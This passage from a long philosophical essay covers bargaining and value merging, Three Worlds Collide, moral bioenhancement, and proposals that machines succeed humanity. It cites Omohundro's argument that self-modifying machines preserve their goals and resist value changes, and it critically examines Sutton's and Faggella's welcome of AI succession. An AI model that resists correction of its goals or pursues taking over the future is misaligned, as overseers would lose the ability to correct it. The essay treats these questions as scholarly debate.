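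Another rule, variance normalisation, uses all of a party's scores instead of only the highest and lowest. It rescales each party's scores so that their variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, equals 1. If X, Y and Z are equally likely, humans and the pleasure side get almost equal weights, and Z wins again.

The two rules can treat a weak party very differently. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures. One party wants a particular future and is indifferent among the other nine, while a second party likes five and dislikes five, including the one the first party wants. If both parties' scores run from 0 to 1, they tie over that future. Variance normalisation multiplies the first party's scores by about 3.3 and the second party's by 2, so the first party wins. This suits someone like the egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself, but it is worse for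 a party with strong views about everything. The parties also have to agree on how likely each future is before they can calculate the variance.

Both rules ignore how likely each side is to win a fight. They recommend Z even when the pleasure side has a 90 percent chance of winning everything and would therefore refuse Z. A weak party would do very well under such a rule if it could persuade the strong party to accept the rule.

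### Bargaining from the disagreement point

Theories of bargaining start from the disagreement point, which is what each side would get without a deal. In the best-known theory, the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the agreement with the largest product of their gains over that point. Doubling all of one party's scores doubles every product and leaves the choice the same, so nobody has to compare the two sides' units.

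Suppose first that both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. The product of their scores is 0 for X, 0 for Y and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for Z. No lottery has a higher product, so the Nash solution is Z. Multiplying the pleasure side's scores by 100, which earlier changed the choice from Z to Y, does not change this solution.

Now suppose the pleasure side can secure 0.75 on its own, leaving humans with 0. Let q be the probability of Z in a lottery between Z and Y. Humans gain 0.7q. The pleasure side gets 1 − 0.2q, which is 0.25 − 0.2q more than it could get alone. The product of these gains, 0.7q × (0.25 − 0.2q), is largest when q = 0.625. Humans can then expect 0.4375 and the pleasure side 0.875. Because the pleasure side can act alone, humans expect more than a third less than the 0.7 they would get from Z.

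Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. It gives each side the same fraction of the most that side could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point, and it makes that fraction as large as possible. The table compares the two solutions and lists humans first in every pair.

| Without a deal | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
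| 0 and 0 | Z for certain: 0.7 and 0.8 | 91% Z, 9% X: 0.73 and 0.73 |
| 0 and 0.75 | 62.5% Z, 37.5% Y: 0.4375 and 0.875 | 56% Z, 44% Y: 0.39 and 0.89 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 32% Z, 68% Y: 0.23 and 0.94 | the same |

In the first row, Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is slightly better for humans, who get less than the pleasure side under Z. In the second row, it is worse for them. Humans could gain up to about 0.72 and the pleasure side only 0.25, and the Nash solution gives humans 61 percent of their maximum and the pleasure side 50 percent. Giving both the same fraction, about 55 percent, therefore takes something from humans, the weaker side. In the last row, the pleasure side has a 90 percent chance of winning a fight, but humans still get more than twice what they could expect from fighting.

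The solutions also differ in whether options that nobody chooses affect the result. Suppose again that both sides get nothing without a deal, but X is now impossible. The Nash solution is still Z, since the parties weren't going to choose X anyway. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, humans get 0.58 instead of 0.73, because the best they could get from any deal is now 0.7 instead of 1. Whether that is fair depends on whether a party should get more for giving up a better outcome that was possible.

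The side with more parties can dominate the Nash solution too. If a hundred pleasure-seekers each bargain as a separate party with one human, the product has a hundred factors for their side and one for the human's. If the disagreement point gives everyone nothing, the solution gives Z a probability of only 5 percent and Y the other 95, and the human's expected value is about 0.035. The human should therefore settle who counts as a party before discussing formulas.

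Peitler and Schlag observe that neither bargaining solution amounts to maximising the preferences of a single planner who satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions. Such a planner values a lottery at the average value of its prizes, so they never strictly prefer it to both prizes. With the pleasure side's weight at exactly 3.5, Y, Z and every lottery between them have the same total, and the planner has no reason to pick the lottery the parties agreed on, which has q = 0.625. Critch lists this among the unsolved problems for his theorem. The parties would have to write the lottery into the agreement instead of relying on weights.

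### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees about probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) dropped that assumption and found that fixed weights no longer work. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

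If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. Alice and Bob could instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. A robot with fixed weights can't deliver this. If Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. Above two thirds, it always gives the whole cake to Alice, and below one third, always to Bob. At exactly one third or two thirds, two divisions score equally, but one of the owners can still expect at most 20.

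Critch and Russell prove a general rule for what the machine must do instead. The machine judges how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. It also multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party had assigned to everything the machine has since observed. After the machine observes a red cake, equal starting weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. If the parties have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

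The consequences are more serious with X, Y and Z. Suppose humans and the pleasure side start with equal weights, and the planner will soon observe whether an event happens that humans think is 90 percent likely and the pleasure side thinks is 10 percent likely. If it happens, humans end up with nine times the pleasure side's weight, and X has the highest total. If it doesn't, the pleasure side has nine times the humans' weight, and Y has the highest total. Each side expects 0.9 from this plan and prefers it to Z, so both would agree to it, although one of them is certain to get nothing.

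Many smaller disagreements can have the same effect. If one party gives each of ten observations a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4, the first party's weight grows to almost 58 times the second's. A party that gave zero probability to something that then happens loses all its weight permanently.

Critch stresses that the parties must accept this shifting of priority or pass up improvements that both want. But the argument applies only if each knows what the other believes and neither wants to change its mind on hearing it, which is a demanding condition. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should move towards his view before betting, or offer him some of her weight in exchange for what he knows. Critch and Russell add that the agreement also has to hold when the bets are settled and the loser would rather not honour it.

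### Whose values survive a merger?

Humans who agree to a merger can keep their values and have them weighted positively in the joint objective, yet still get nothing they value, as the row with a weight of 100 shows. They would be safer demanding a minimum share of the outcome, whatever the planner observes later. Under the 90 percent bet, a guarantee of Z would lower the humans' expected utility from 0.9 to 0.7 and the pleasure side's from 0.9 to 0.8. That reduction seems reasonable, because without the guarantee the loser of the bet would lose everything permanently.

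Some methods alter the parties' values before adding them up. *Combining individual preference utility functions*, an online forum post, describes a concern that simple summing could give a majority too much power, since many people have preferences about how others live. One remedy it considers is to leave out all such preferences. This would stop a majority from imposing its religion, but it would also exclude a person's wish that strangers be free from oppression. A milder remedy excludes only the wish that others suffer, though the post notes that wanting high status is hard to separate from wanting others to have low status. Much of humans' objection to Y may be a preference about how other minds live, and the broader filter would remove it from their score before planning began.

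The parties can also adopt the joint objective as their own values. Suppose humans and the pleasure side each come to value the average of their two original utility functions. If a third party then joins and the coalition averages its shared objective equally with the newcomer's, the newcomer's values make up half of the new objective, and the original values of humans and the pleasure side make up a quarter each. This rule favors latecomers, because the original values of earlier members lose weight every time the coalition grows. The earlier members may not mind, since each merger also changes what they want.

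Critch suggests that if a person is in effect acting on a mixture of outlooks, and experience shifts the weight towards one of them, the person might feel that they have found the answer to a moral question.

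## What does an offer to replace one's values look like?

The planners that Harsanyi and Critch described act on other people's values without changing those people. An offer can go further and ask the parties to change, so that they all end up wanting much the same things. The best-known example is *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published in eight instalments in 2009. He wrote it partly to illustrate points in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. In *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, the science fiction writer Peter Watts compared the novella to something Jonathan Swift might have written if he had known game theory.

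In the story, ships cross between stars only through fixed links called starlines. An exploding star draws a human research ship to a distant system, where it meets ships from two unknown species. The first, the Babyeaters, have far more children than they can raise and eat most of them when the children are already old enough to think and feel. The children take days to die in their parents' stomachs. Eating one's children is central to what the Babyeaters mean by being good, so they don't see it as a sad necessity.

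The human crew can think only of exterminating the Babyeaters, imprisoning them forever or leaving them alone, and finds all three unacceptable. Then the second species, the Super Happy People, arrives. They have abolished pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict among themselves and devote their lives to pleasure. They also feel other creatures' suffering as their own. Humans horrify them much as the Babyeaters horrify humans, because humans have the technology to end their own pain but haven't used it.

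Akon, the human commander, protests that people chose to keep pain. The Super Happies' negotiator replies that her species cares less about that choice than his does. She adds that human children never made it, and that when they hurt they only want the pain to stop. Akon has no good answer, and he later wonders why his society only partly numbs the pain when a ten-year-old breaks a finger.

The humans are in a poor position to complain about interference. Before hearing the Super Happies' offer, the crew had worked out a plan for the Babyeaters, and nobody had thought of giving the Babyeaters anything in return. The crew would alter the children's brains, sterilize the adults and imprison those who resisted. If prison cost too much, they would kill most of the adults and keep a few to preserve the culture.

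### The terms

The Super Happies' negotiator proposes to "combine and compromise the utility functions of the three species" until each finds the result good enough, and to compensate each species for every change the others demand of it.

| | Gives up | Takes on | Receives | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Babyeaters** | Eating conscious children | Children who flee, scream and object but become conscious only after the hunt | Two other species that also eat infants | The Super Happies change them by force |
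| **Humans** | Bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Bearing extra infants and eating most of them just before they become conscious; the Super Happies' counterpart of love, which involves sharing thoughts | Super Happies who like more complex pleasures, make art that humans enjoy and have a sense of humour | The negotiator doesn't say, but hopes humans will be "more reasonable" than the Babyeaters |
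| **Super Happies** | Some of the simplicity of their pleasures | Bearing and eating infants; humour and human-style art | Neighbours whose suffering no longer hurts them; sex with humans through mechanical aids | They wrote the terms |

Most of the compensation consists of changes in someone else. Humans get neighbours with better taste, and the Babyeaters get neighbours who do what Babyeaters consider right. These changes are valuable only to those who care how others live. The earlier forum post on combining utility functions discusses the option of leaving out all preferences of that kind. The Babyeaters' compensation would then count for nothing. But the Super Happies' complaint about human pain might not count either, and without that complaint they would have no reason to demand anything of humans.

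The offer also requires a concession from humans that they don't get to negotiate. Because humans want the Babyeaters to stop eating conscious children, the Super Happies reason that humans owe the Babyeaters something in return and must begin eating infants themselves. The Babyeaters reject the deal, but the other two species adopt the practice anyway. When a reader asked why anyone would compensate a party that had refused, Yudkowsky answered that the Super Happies were being nice. He had meant them to be "as nice as an alien species can possibly get" while remaining irrevocably opposed to human values. He added that some readers had begun to agree with them, and he wondered how that would turn out in real life.

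The proposal begins as a merger but ends as a conversion, because the Super Happies want to alter the species until their wants overlap. They protect their own central value by accepting more complex pleasures only if their total pleasure doesn't fall much. Humans get no similar guarantee for anything they care about.

### Two endings

Akon decides to accept. He believes the Super Happies would have offered the same terms if they had been the weaker side, and he admits humans would not have. He thinks of the prisoner's dilemma and concludes that the aliens have cooperated as fairly as they know how, so humans should do the same. He warns the negotiator that he can't speak for all humankind. She replies that he seems a fairly ordinary decision-maker, so his choice is strong evidence of what others would choose. Moments later her ship destroys the Babyeater ship, whose crew had turned her down.

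In what Yudkowsky called the "Normal Ending", the deal goes ahead. A quarter of Akon's crew kill themselves when they learn the terms. On Earth, so many people kill themselves, often along with their children, that the government refuses to publish the figures. The Super Happies change too, as agreed, and by the time they arrive to transform everyone, they have changed enough to build ships that humans find beautiful. Akon reflects that the survivors will regret the suicides far more once they think more like Super Happies, and that they will also come to regret not having eaten the infants' bodies. He pinches his arm to feel pain one last time and weeps. In the closing words, he lives "happily ever after".

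The "True Ending" depends on a discovery the ship's engineer makes during the talks. Any ship with a medium-sized star drive can make a star explode, which would also destroy the starlines attached to it. The crew first consider blowing up a star where they are, but that would also cut the Super Happies off from the Babyeaters, and the Babyeaters' children would go on dying forever.

In this ending the Ship's Confessor, an adviser who has sworn never to take command, knocks Akon out with a stun weapon. He grants that Akon was sane, but stuns him because Akon was honest and would have kept his word. The ship then returns to Huygens, the inhabited system the aliens would have to pass through to reach Earth, and makes its star explode. The planet gets 3 hours and 41 minutes' warning, too little to evacuate even a tenth of its children. Its president threatens to destroy the ship unless it waits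 nine hours, and her own Confessor stuns her. The ship's final report ends with the pilot shouting "To live, and occasionally be unhappy!" Fifteen billion people die, along with the crew. The Super Happies can no longer reach the rest of humanity but can still rescue the Babyeaters' children.

The crew let the Super Happies leave believing they had a deal, then used the time to make the deal impossible to carry out. Perhaps a promise made under such pressure isn't binding. But the people of Huygens had threatened nobody, and they had no more say in their deaths than the people of Earth had in Akon's agreement.

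### The readers who would have accepted

Yudkowsky published the offer before either ending. He told readers that the second ending would count as the true one only if somebody proposed its solution in time. Somebody did, suggesting that the crew jump back one star and blow it up. Yudkowsky clearly wanted readers to take seriously how bad the offer was, but many of them didn't think it was so bad.

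All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a fan-written wiki, says that preferring the Normal Ending is one of the most common reactions to the story. Nobody appears to have counted, but several readers took that view in the comments under the story. One said he would rather have accepted the offer, partly because a species that expands so fast would probably soon find another route to humanity. Others couldn't see why losing pain, or eating infants that had never been conscious, was bad enough to justify killing 15 billion people.

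According to the All The Tropes wiki page, people usually object to a life of pure pleasure because they imagine something like a rat pressing a pedal to stimulate its own brain until it dies, with no friends, discoveries or achievements. But the Super Happies have friends, invent things, explore the stars and know more science than humans do. The page describes the choice between being Socrates dissatisfied and Archimedes satisfied as much harder than the old choice between being Socrates dissatisfied and a pig satisfied.

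That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a Super Happy life is worthless, but a weaker one to Akon's crew. They already had attachments, projects and ideas about love that the offer would alter, so they were not in the position of someone choosing which of two lives to be born into. A person can admire Archimedes without wanting to be turned into him, so admiring the result of such a change doesn't settle whether it could be rational to agree to it.

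Another reader thought the story made the offer look too attractive by describing it as human life minus suffering. In his view, the Super Happies couldn't remove pain and leave the rest of a person untouched. Without shame and guilt, people would act on cruel impulses that they now hold back, so the Super Happies would have to remove those impulses as well. That change would have side effects that required further changes. Sane humans who can't suffer don't exist naturally, so the Super Happies would have no example to copy. They would probably steer each repair towards the kind of mind they understood best, their own. He suggested that people would keep more of themselves if they controlled the alterations.

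A serious practical objection is that the negotiator names three things humans must lose but doesn't say who will decide when the work is finished. A party that signs such an agreement approves the first alteration but has no say over later repairs. Worse, each repair changes the people who might have objected to the next one.

The disagreement among readers is weak evidence about what people in general would choose, because an author can make any option look better by adjusting the details. Few readers would have hesitated to destroy Huygens's star if the system had been empty, and few would have defended the Super Happies if they had asked humans to give up friendship. One commenter said he preferred explicit arguments because readers' moral opinions can shift with the choice and order of the dilemmas. The story is more useful for examining how such an offer works than for deciding whether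 anyone should accept it.

### Who decided what was fair?

The Super Happies wrote the proposal, judged it fair and accepted it. A reader asked how they could call it fair when the Babyeaters had rejected it. He thought the Super Happies should have offered more in return until they reached terms the Babyeaters would accept, even if they would then refuse those terms themselves. The two sides would at least have had two positions to bargain between.

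Suppose the Babyeaters value their present way of life at 100. They value a life in which they eat only unconscious children at 20, and each of the two other species that takes up infant-eating adds 15. The deal then gives them 20 + 15 + 15 = 50, so they refuse it. If a larger concession could bring them to 100 or more, and the other species still gained by their own values, everyone could agree to it. If no concession could, then no agreement would leave the Babyeaters as well off as before, and what the Super Happies call a compromise is a conquest, although they give more in return than most conquerors do. It might still be right, but the justification would have to be that the Babyeaters' children are dying in agony and never agreed to that, since their parents refused the bargain.

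The case against humans is weaker than the case against the Babyeaters, since human parents don't eat their children, and that ought to have allowed milder terms. One reader proposed a counteroffer that nobody in the story makes, in which people's capacity for pain would be off by default but they could turn it on. Children would no longer suffer for a philosophy they had never heard of, and adults who valued the full range of human feeling could keep it.

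The Super Happies could also have avoided feeling human pain without asking anything of humans. Their negotiator says that if they ever meet a species they can't repair, they will alter their own empathy so that they feel an urge to relieve that species' pain instead of feeling the pain themselves. They could have done this with humans and then offered painkillers to anyone who wanted them, but they don't consider it because humans can be repaired. They seem to change themselves only when they can't change someone else or when they owe someone compensation.

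The offer also doesn't include a rule for combining values in later mergers, and humans should care a great deal about which rule is used. A reader asked what would happen if the Super Happies went on meeting one species after another, each pulling their values in the same direction. If they averaged their values equally with each newcomer's, which favours latecomers, human values would make up only 1/1,024 of the result after ten mergers, or about 0.1 percent. If the members instead recalculated each time so that every original species had an equal share, human values would still make up one eleventh, or about 9 percent.

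Weighting each species by its population would be even worse for humans. Akon's crew observe that the Super Happy ship grows by 2 percent an hour as it feeds on debris from the exploding star, which is enough for it to split in two every 35 hours. At that rate, and with enough debris, one ship could become about a million and a half within 30 days, leaving humans with almost no weight.

### Abolishing suffering

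Some real proposals resemble parts of the Super Happies' offer. The closest comes from the British philosopher David Pearce. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a 1995 online manifesto, he argued that people should use genetic engineering and other biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life.

Pearce proposes to keep the ups and downs of experience but raise them to a higher level, so that people live on gradients of well-being rather than in the same constant bliss. A person would still feel better at a concert than in a traffic jam and would still pull a hand away from a flame, but even the bad moments would be pleasant. Pearce argues that people could keep their existing values and preferences through this change, and so it differs from what the Super Happies demand.

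The claim is plausible up to a point. Suppose someone's experiences range from −10 to 10, and biotechnology adds 15 to each, so they range from 5 to 25. Every comparison between two experiences stays the same, much as adding five to all the ice cream scores left every choice the same. The argument works less well for people who value an unpleasant feeling for its own sake. A widow may want to grieve for her husband, and she may not regard a slightly lower degree of happiness as grief, in which case the higher range would remove something she wants to keep.

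A real brain also might not shift so neatly. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene* (Habib et al., 2019) describes a Scottish woman with a rare mutation who feels almost no pain and very little anxiety. She has led an ordinary life, which counts against the idea that people need suffering to function, but she has also burned herself without noticing and reports memory lapses. One patient can't settle the question, but her case shows that an otherwise recognisable human being can suffer little.

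Pearce relies mainly on choice to bring the change about. As genetic screening and editing improve, he expects parents to choose genes that make their children happier, which he thinks will gradually raise everyone's usual mood. Adults who refuse can go on as they are, but their children are a harder case. If the aim is to end all suffering, a family that refuses on its children's behalf prevents that, and a supporter of abolition could then use the same argument that the Super Happies' negotiator used against Akon. Pearce's plan also extends to wild animals, including predators that he would redesign to no longer hunt. Animals can't refuse, but the deep ecologists in Tomasik's example would refuse on their behalf.

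### Making people more moral

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want to change people's motives more than their moods. They set out their argument in a 2008 article and expanded it in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human moral feelings evolved in small groups, so people care most about those near them and about the near future, while modern technology lets a few people do enormous damage. They are especially concerned about what they call Ultimate Harm, an event that would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Making people cleverer might increase the danger, because a few clever and malicious people could cause such an event. Persson and Savulescu therefore argue that society should look for drugs or genetic changes that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and use them alongside ordinary moral education.

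Moral bioenhancement is such an offer. It promises safety to everyone and would most change the values of people who care least about others. In their 2008 article, Persson and Savulescu concluded that these people are also the least likely to volunteer. They argued that if safe and effective treatments ever existed, there would be strong reasons to make them obligatory, as education is, which would mean treating even those who refused.

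Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that no such treatment exists and that the research is at an early stage. The hormone oxytocin, for example, has made people more trusting in some experiments, but other work suggests that the effect mainly favours members of one's own group, which is close to the opposite of what Persson and Savulescu want.

The British philosopher John Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that people must remain free to do wrong if doing right is to have any worth. Persson and Savulescu replied that someone who is kind by nature is no less free than someone who is cruel. They then imagined a God Machine that reads everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when a person intends to do something terrible, such as murder. The would-be murderer changes his mind and never knows why. Persson and Savulescu concede that the machine takes away some freedom, but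 think preventing such crimes could be worth the loss.

Their reply answers Harris better than it answers someone who asks what counts as a moral improvement. The Babyeaters would have described universal infant-eating as one. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but people disagree much more about how far altruism should extend, whether it should include animals, and how to weigh it against justice. A government that could raise altruism by decree would have to choose a version, and afterwards the population would be inclined to approve of the choice.

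Parker Crutchfield (2019), in *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert*, argued that if society ought to make moral bioenhancement compulsory, it should also administer the treatment without telling the recipients. He treats compulsory enhancement as a matter of public health and claims that a secret programme would promote liberty, equality, autonomy and overall benefit better than an open one. His conclusion depends on compulsion being justified, so a reader who rejects compulsion can take the secrecy it would call for as another reason to reject it.

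The comparison is partly right, because an open programme needs inspectors and penalties for people who avoid the treatment, and a secret one doesn't. But the secret programme avoids penalties only because nobody knows there is anything to refuse. Under the Super Happies' offer, people at least heard the terms and had time to say goodbye to their old selves. Under Crutchfield's programme, people would notice only that their opinions had shifted, and would probably assume they had thought things over. Imposing an outcome by deceit counts as defection however good the outcome is. Secrecy would also make mistakes hard to correct, since the public couldn't complain about a programme it had never heard of.

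### Machines as heirs

Others expect machines to take over from humanity, and some welcome this. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training machines through rewards), gave his reasons in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that nobody controls the world or speaks for all of it, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He concluded that a succession to digital intelligence, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable, and he encouraged people to feel proud of it, as they might of their children's success.

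The four steps amount to a prediction, and each can be disputed. Governments have sometimes restricted dangerous technologies without a world government, and intelligent people don't always hold power over less intelligent ones. Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't show that the outcome would be good. That claim depends on Sutton's comparison with children, which holds only if the machines inherit something their makers value. Parents can usually count on their children to share many of their feelings because of their shared biology and upbringing, but people who build a machine can't assume it will share theirs.

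Daniel Faggella, an American writer and the founder of an AI research firm, argues that the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He promoted the idea at a symposium in San Francisco in June 2025. He thinks a worthy successor would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. He doesn't want developers to rush, and has called for international coordination to keep them from building an unworthy successor first.

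Both men offer people a part in bringing about something greater than humanity, rather than a happier life in exchange for new values. Nobody's values need to change, because the machines' values would govern the future in place of human ones. A person could therefore keep every conviction and still lose all influence over what happens. In the earlier example, humans would go on valuing X at 1 while the universe moved towards something else.

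Someone who believes that conscious machines could create far more value than people could might accept being succeeded by them without changing their values. The difficulty is with people who don't believe this. Sutton told Patel that he wanted change to be voluntary and that it was important that nobody impose it. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that the succession is inevitable, because refusing an inevitable event can't prevent it. Faggella's test has a similar problem. He defines a worthy successor by what people would gladly prefer, but people would not all prefer the same thing, and a machine that determines the future of life would determine it even for those who objected.

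## Can it be rational to let one's values be replaced?

A person altered by the Super Happies would be glad of it afterwards, and someone who had gone through successful moral enhancement probably would be too. Philosophers disagree about whether this later gladness gives anyone a reason to accept the change beforehand. On the simplest view it doesn't, because people can only choose by the values they have at the time.

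### Judging by present values

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that machines able to rewrite their own programs will, apart from a few odd cases, want to preserve their utility functions. A machine that changes its goals changes everything it will do from then on. If an arsonist persuades a book-loving machine to adopt the goal of burning books, the machine will spend the rest of its existence working against what it wanted when it agreed.

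In one thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people. He judges a change in his values as he would any other event, by evaluating its consequences with the values he has now.

The argument sometimes favours accepting. Someone who cares only about her own future pleasure should accept almost any conversion that would make her happier, because her present values recommend it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot that wants to win as many games of chess as possible. It would resist being made to value checkers too, since it would then play less chess. But actors with aims other than their own pleasure can also do best by changing them. Omohundro thinks a very poor system might take payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a defeated system facing destruction might instead accept new goals that preserve some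 of its old ones.

Suppose the chess robot can afford only enough electricity for 100 more games. A sponsor offers enough for 1,000 if the robot will come to value checkers as much as chess. The robot expects that it would then split the games evenly, so it would play 500 games of chess instead of 100. It should accept because it loves chess.

A conversion can therefore be rational and still be a bad bargain, since the side offering it may also be threatening to destroy those who refuse. Accepting such an offer shows that people thought refusing would be worse, but not that the terms were fair or that the new values were better.

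### Why later approval is weak evidence

The proposer of a utopia might reply that people are poor judges of lives they haven't tried, and that everyone who has made the change recommends it. We normally take such reports seriously, but they are much weaker evidence if the change itself makes people approve of it. If ten friends move to Lisbon and all love it, that is a good reason to consider Lisbon, but a much worse one if something in the city's water makes people love it.

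The philosopher Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, studied a natural version of this problem. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences that people adjust in this way to what they can get "adaptive preferences". A utilitarian who only wants to satisfy preferences would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he doesn't want them. But as Elster argued, it is hard to justify this by the fox's preferences when he thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them.

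In a preface to Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton also argues that if people's preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, and the rule that we should satisfy preferences would no longer favour one policy over another. Someone who can rewrite people's preferences can make almost any policy satisfy them. The Super Happies could make humans approve of constant pleasure, and the Babyeaters, with the same technology, could make them approve of eating conscious children.

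Suppose half of all proposed utopias are good, and people with unaltered values end up approving of 90 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones. Their approval then raises the chance that a utopia is good from 50 to 75 percent. If the proposer instead alters people so that they approve of every utopia, their approval leaves the chance at 50 percent.

A similar difficulty affects "nudges", in which an official or employer arranges options to steer people's choices without forbidding any. One test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether the people it steers approve of it by their own judgment. The British philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's objection that some nudges lead people into experiences that change their values, and people may approve afterwards only because their values have changed.

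Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences that adapt to circumstances are fully rational. A footballer who takes up chess after injuring his knee isn't fooling himself, even though he would never have cared about chess if he could still run. Alexandra Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* goes further and argues that it sometimes seems morally right to satisfy people by changing their preferences instead of changing the facts to fit them.

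*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) proposes a way to distinguish the fox from the footballer. The fox says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, but he couldn't keep giving that reason if he knew that he had lowered his opinion of them because they were out of reach. By contrast, a constantly hungry woman who deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food knows why she has that taste.

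Humans who accepted the Super Happies' offer would also know why they had changed, so Colburn's complaint about the fox wouldn't apply to them. Their approval would still be almost no evidence that the new life was better, because the alteration would produce it either way.

### Could one's present values be wrong?

So far we have assumed that people should trust their current values, but most people suspect that some of their moral opinions are mistaken. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik notes that with different genes and a different upbringing, you would have held other people's values. Arguments you will never hear might also have persuaded you to adopt them. Other people's beliefs are therefore some evidence of what you would believe if you had thought everything through.

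The strength of this argument depends on how much a person doubts her own values. Suppose she values X at 1, Y at 0 and Z at 0.7, but thinks there is some chance that full reflection would lead her to the pleasure side's scores of 0, 1 and 0.8. If that chance is 10 percent, the expected scores are 0.9 for X, 0.1 for Y and 0.71 for Z, so she should still choose X. She should switch to Z only if the chance exceeds about 27 percent, and to Y only if it exceeds about 78 percent. These figures assume that the two views share a common scale, which is as hard to establish for two views considered by one person as for the views of two people.

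Moderate doubt is thus a reason to accept a hybrid, but a poor reason to accept only bliss and an even poorer one to accept a permanent conversion. If she stays as she is, she can keep listening and may one day find that the pleasure side was right, but once converted, she would probably never discover that it was wrong.

Other people's views are also better evidence of her own considered judgment if people would come to agree on reflection. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the American philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want above all to reduce suffering. The two groups often share habits of thought and blogging communities. Yet classical utilitarians who could arrange the whole universe to suit their theory would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians would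 leave it empty. Carlsmith regards the hope that humans would converge on reflection as convenient and, so far, undefended. If they would not converge, the pleasure side's opinion is good evidence of what that side wants but of little else.

Moral realists, who believe that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, have another argument for accepting the offer. If there are such facts, a person's values can be mistaken, and replacing them could correct the mistake. Someone who wants above all to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, would then have a reason to accept even by her present values.

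She would still need to know that the new values were correct. A pill that instilled the true morality and a pill that instilled a false one could leave their takers equally certain. She would need evidence before taking a pill, and if the evidence was good enough, she could change her mind without taking one.

A pill that changed someone's values would help only if she already accepted a moral conclusion but couldn't bring herself to feel or act accordingly. Someone convinced that distant strangers matter as much as her neighbours might take a drug that made her care about them equally, and her present judgment would support this. The utopian offer is much harder to justify this way, because the Super Happies want to alter people they have failed to persuade.

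### Choosing for a future self

Weighing consequences by present values also requires knowing what the consequences will be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that we can't know this for some of the most important choices in life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an experience can transform someone by teaching her what something is like, which she couldn't have learned otherwise, and by changing her core preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time does both.

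In an example from Paul's *The Transformative Experience*, you have a single chance to become a vampire. You would be immortal and strong, and you would drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and family have already become vampires and tell you it is the best thing ever. Paul (2019) stresses that you can't know what being a vampire is like, however much you learn beforehand.

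Paul concludes that you can't make this choice by imagining each life and comparing how good it would be. She suggests deciding instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like, including the preferences you would have in it.

The friends have lived as both humans and vampires, which would normally make them ideal advisers. But becoming vampires also changed the standards they use to compare the two, so their enthusiasm is suspect for the same reason as the enthusiasm for Lisbon.

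Paul's suggestion works best when your present values would tolerate either outcome. Gandhi doesn't need to know how it feels to enjoy killing, because he already knows that people would die. Humans can likewise judge much of the Super Happies' offer by consequences they already know. They know they would be eating infants, even though they can't imagine what sharing thoughts with a lover would be like.

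Pettigrew thinks people can choose rationally even when their values will change. He says he wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) after a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. He proposes that people facing such choices should treat themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. Each outcome gets a weighted average of the scores these selves would give it, and the person should choose the option with the highest expected average.

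To apply the rule to Jones and the hypnotist, suppose the past and present Jones both score a life of quiet restaurants at 60 and a life of loud ones at 20. After hypnosis, Jones would score the loud life at 90. If Jones refuses, the future Jones will keep the same tastes and still score the quiet life at 60.

| | Past Jones | Present Jones | Future Jones | Average with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | Average with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
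|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse (quiet life) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Accept (loud life) | 20 | 20 | 90 | 62 | 48 |

Jones should accept if the future self gets more than about 57 percent of the weight, and refuse otherwise. The choice of weights therefore determines the answer, as it did when two parties merged their aims.

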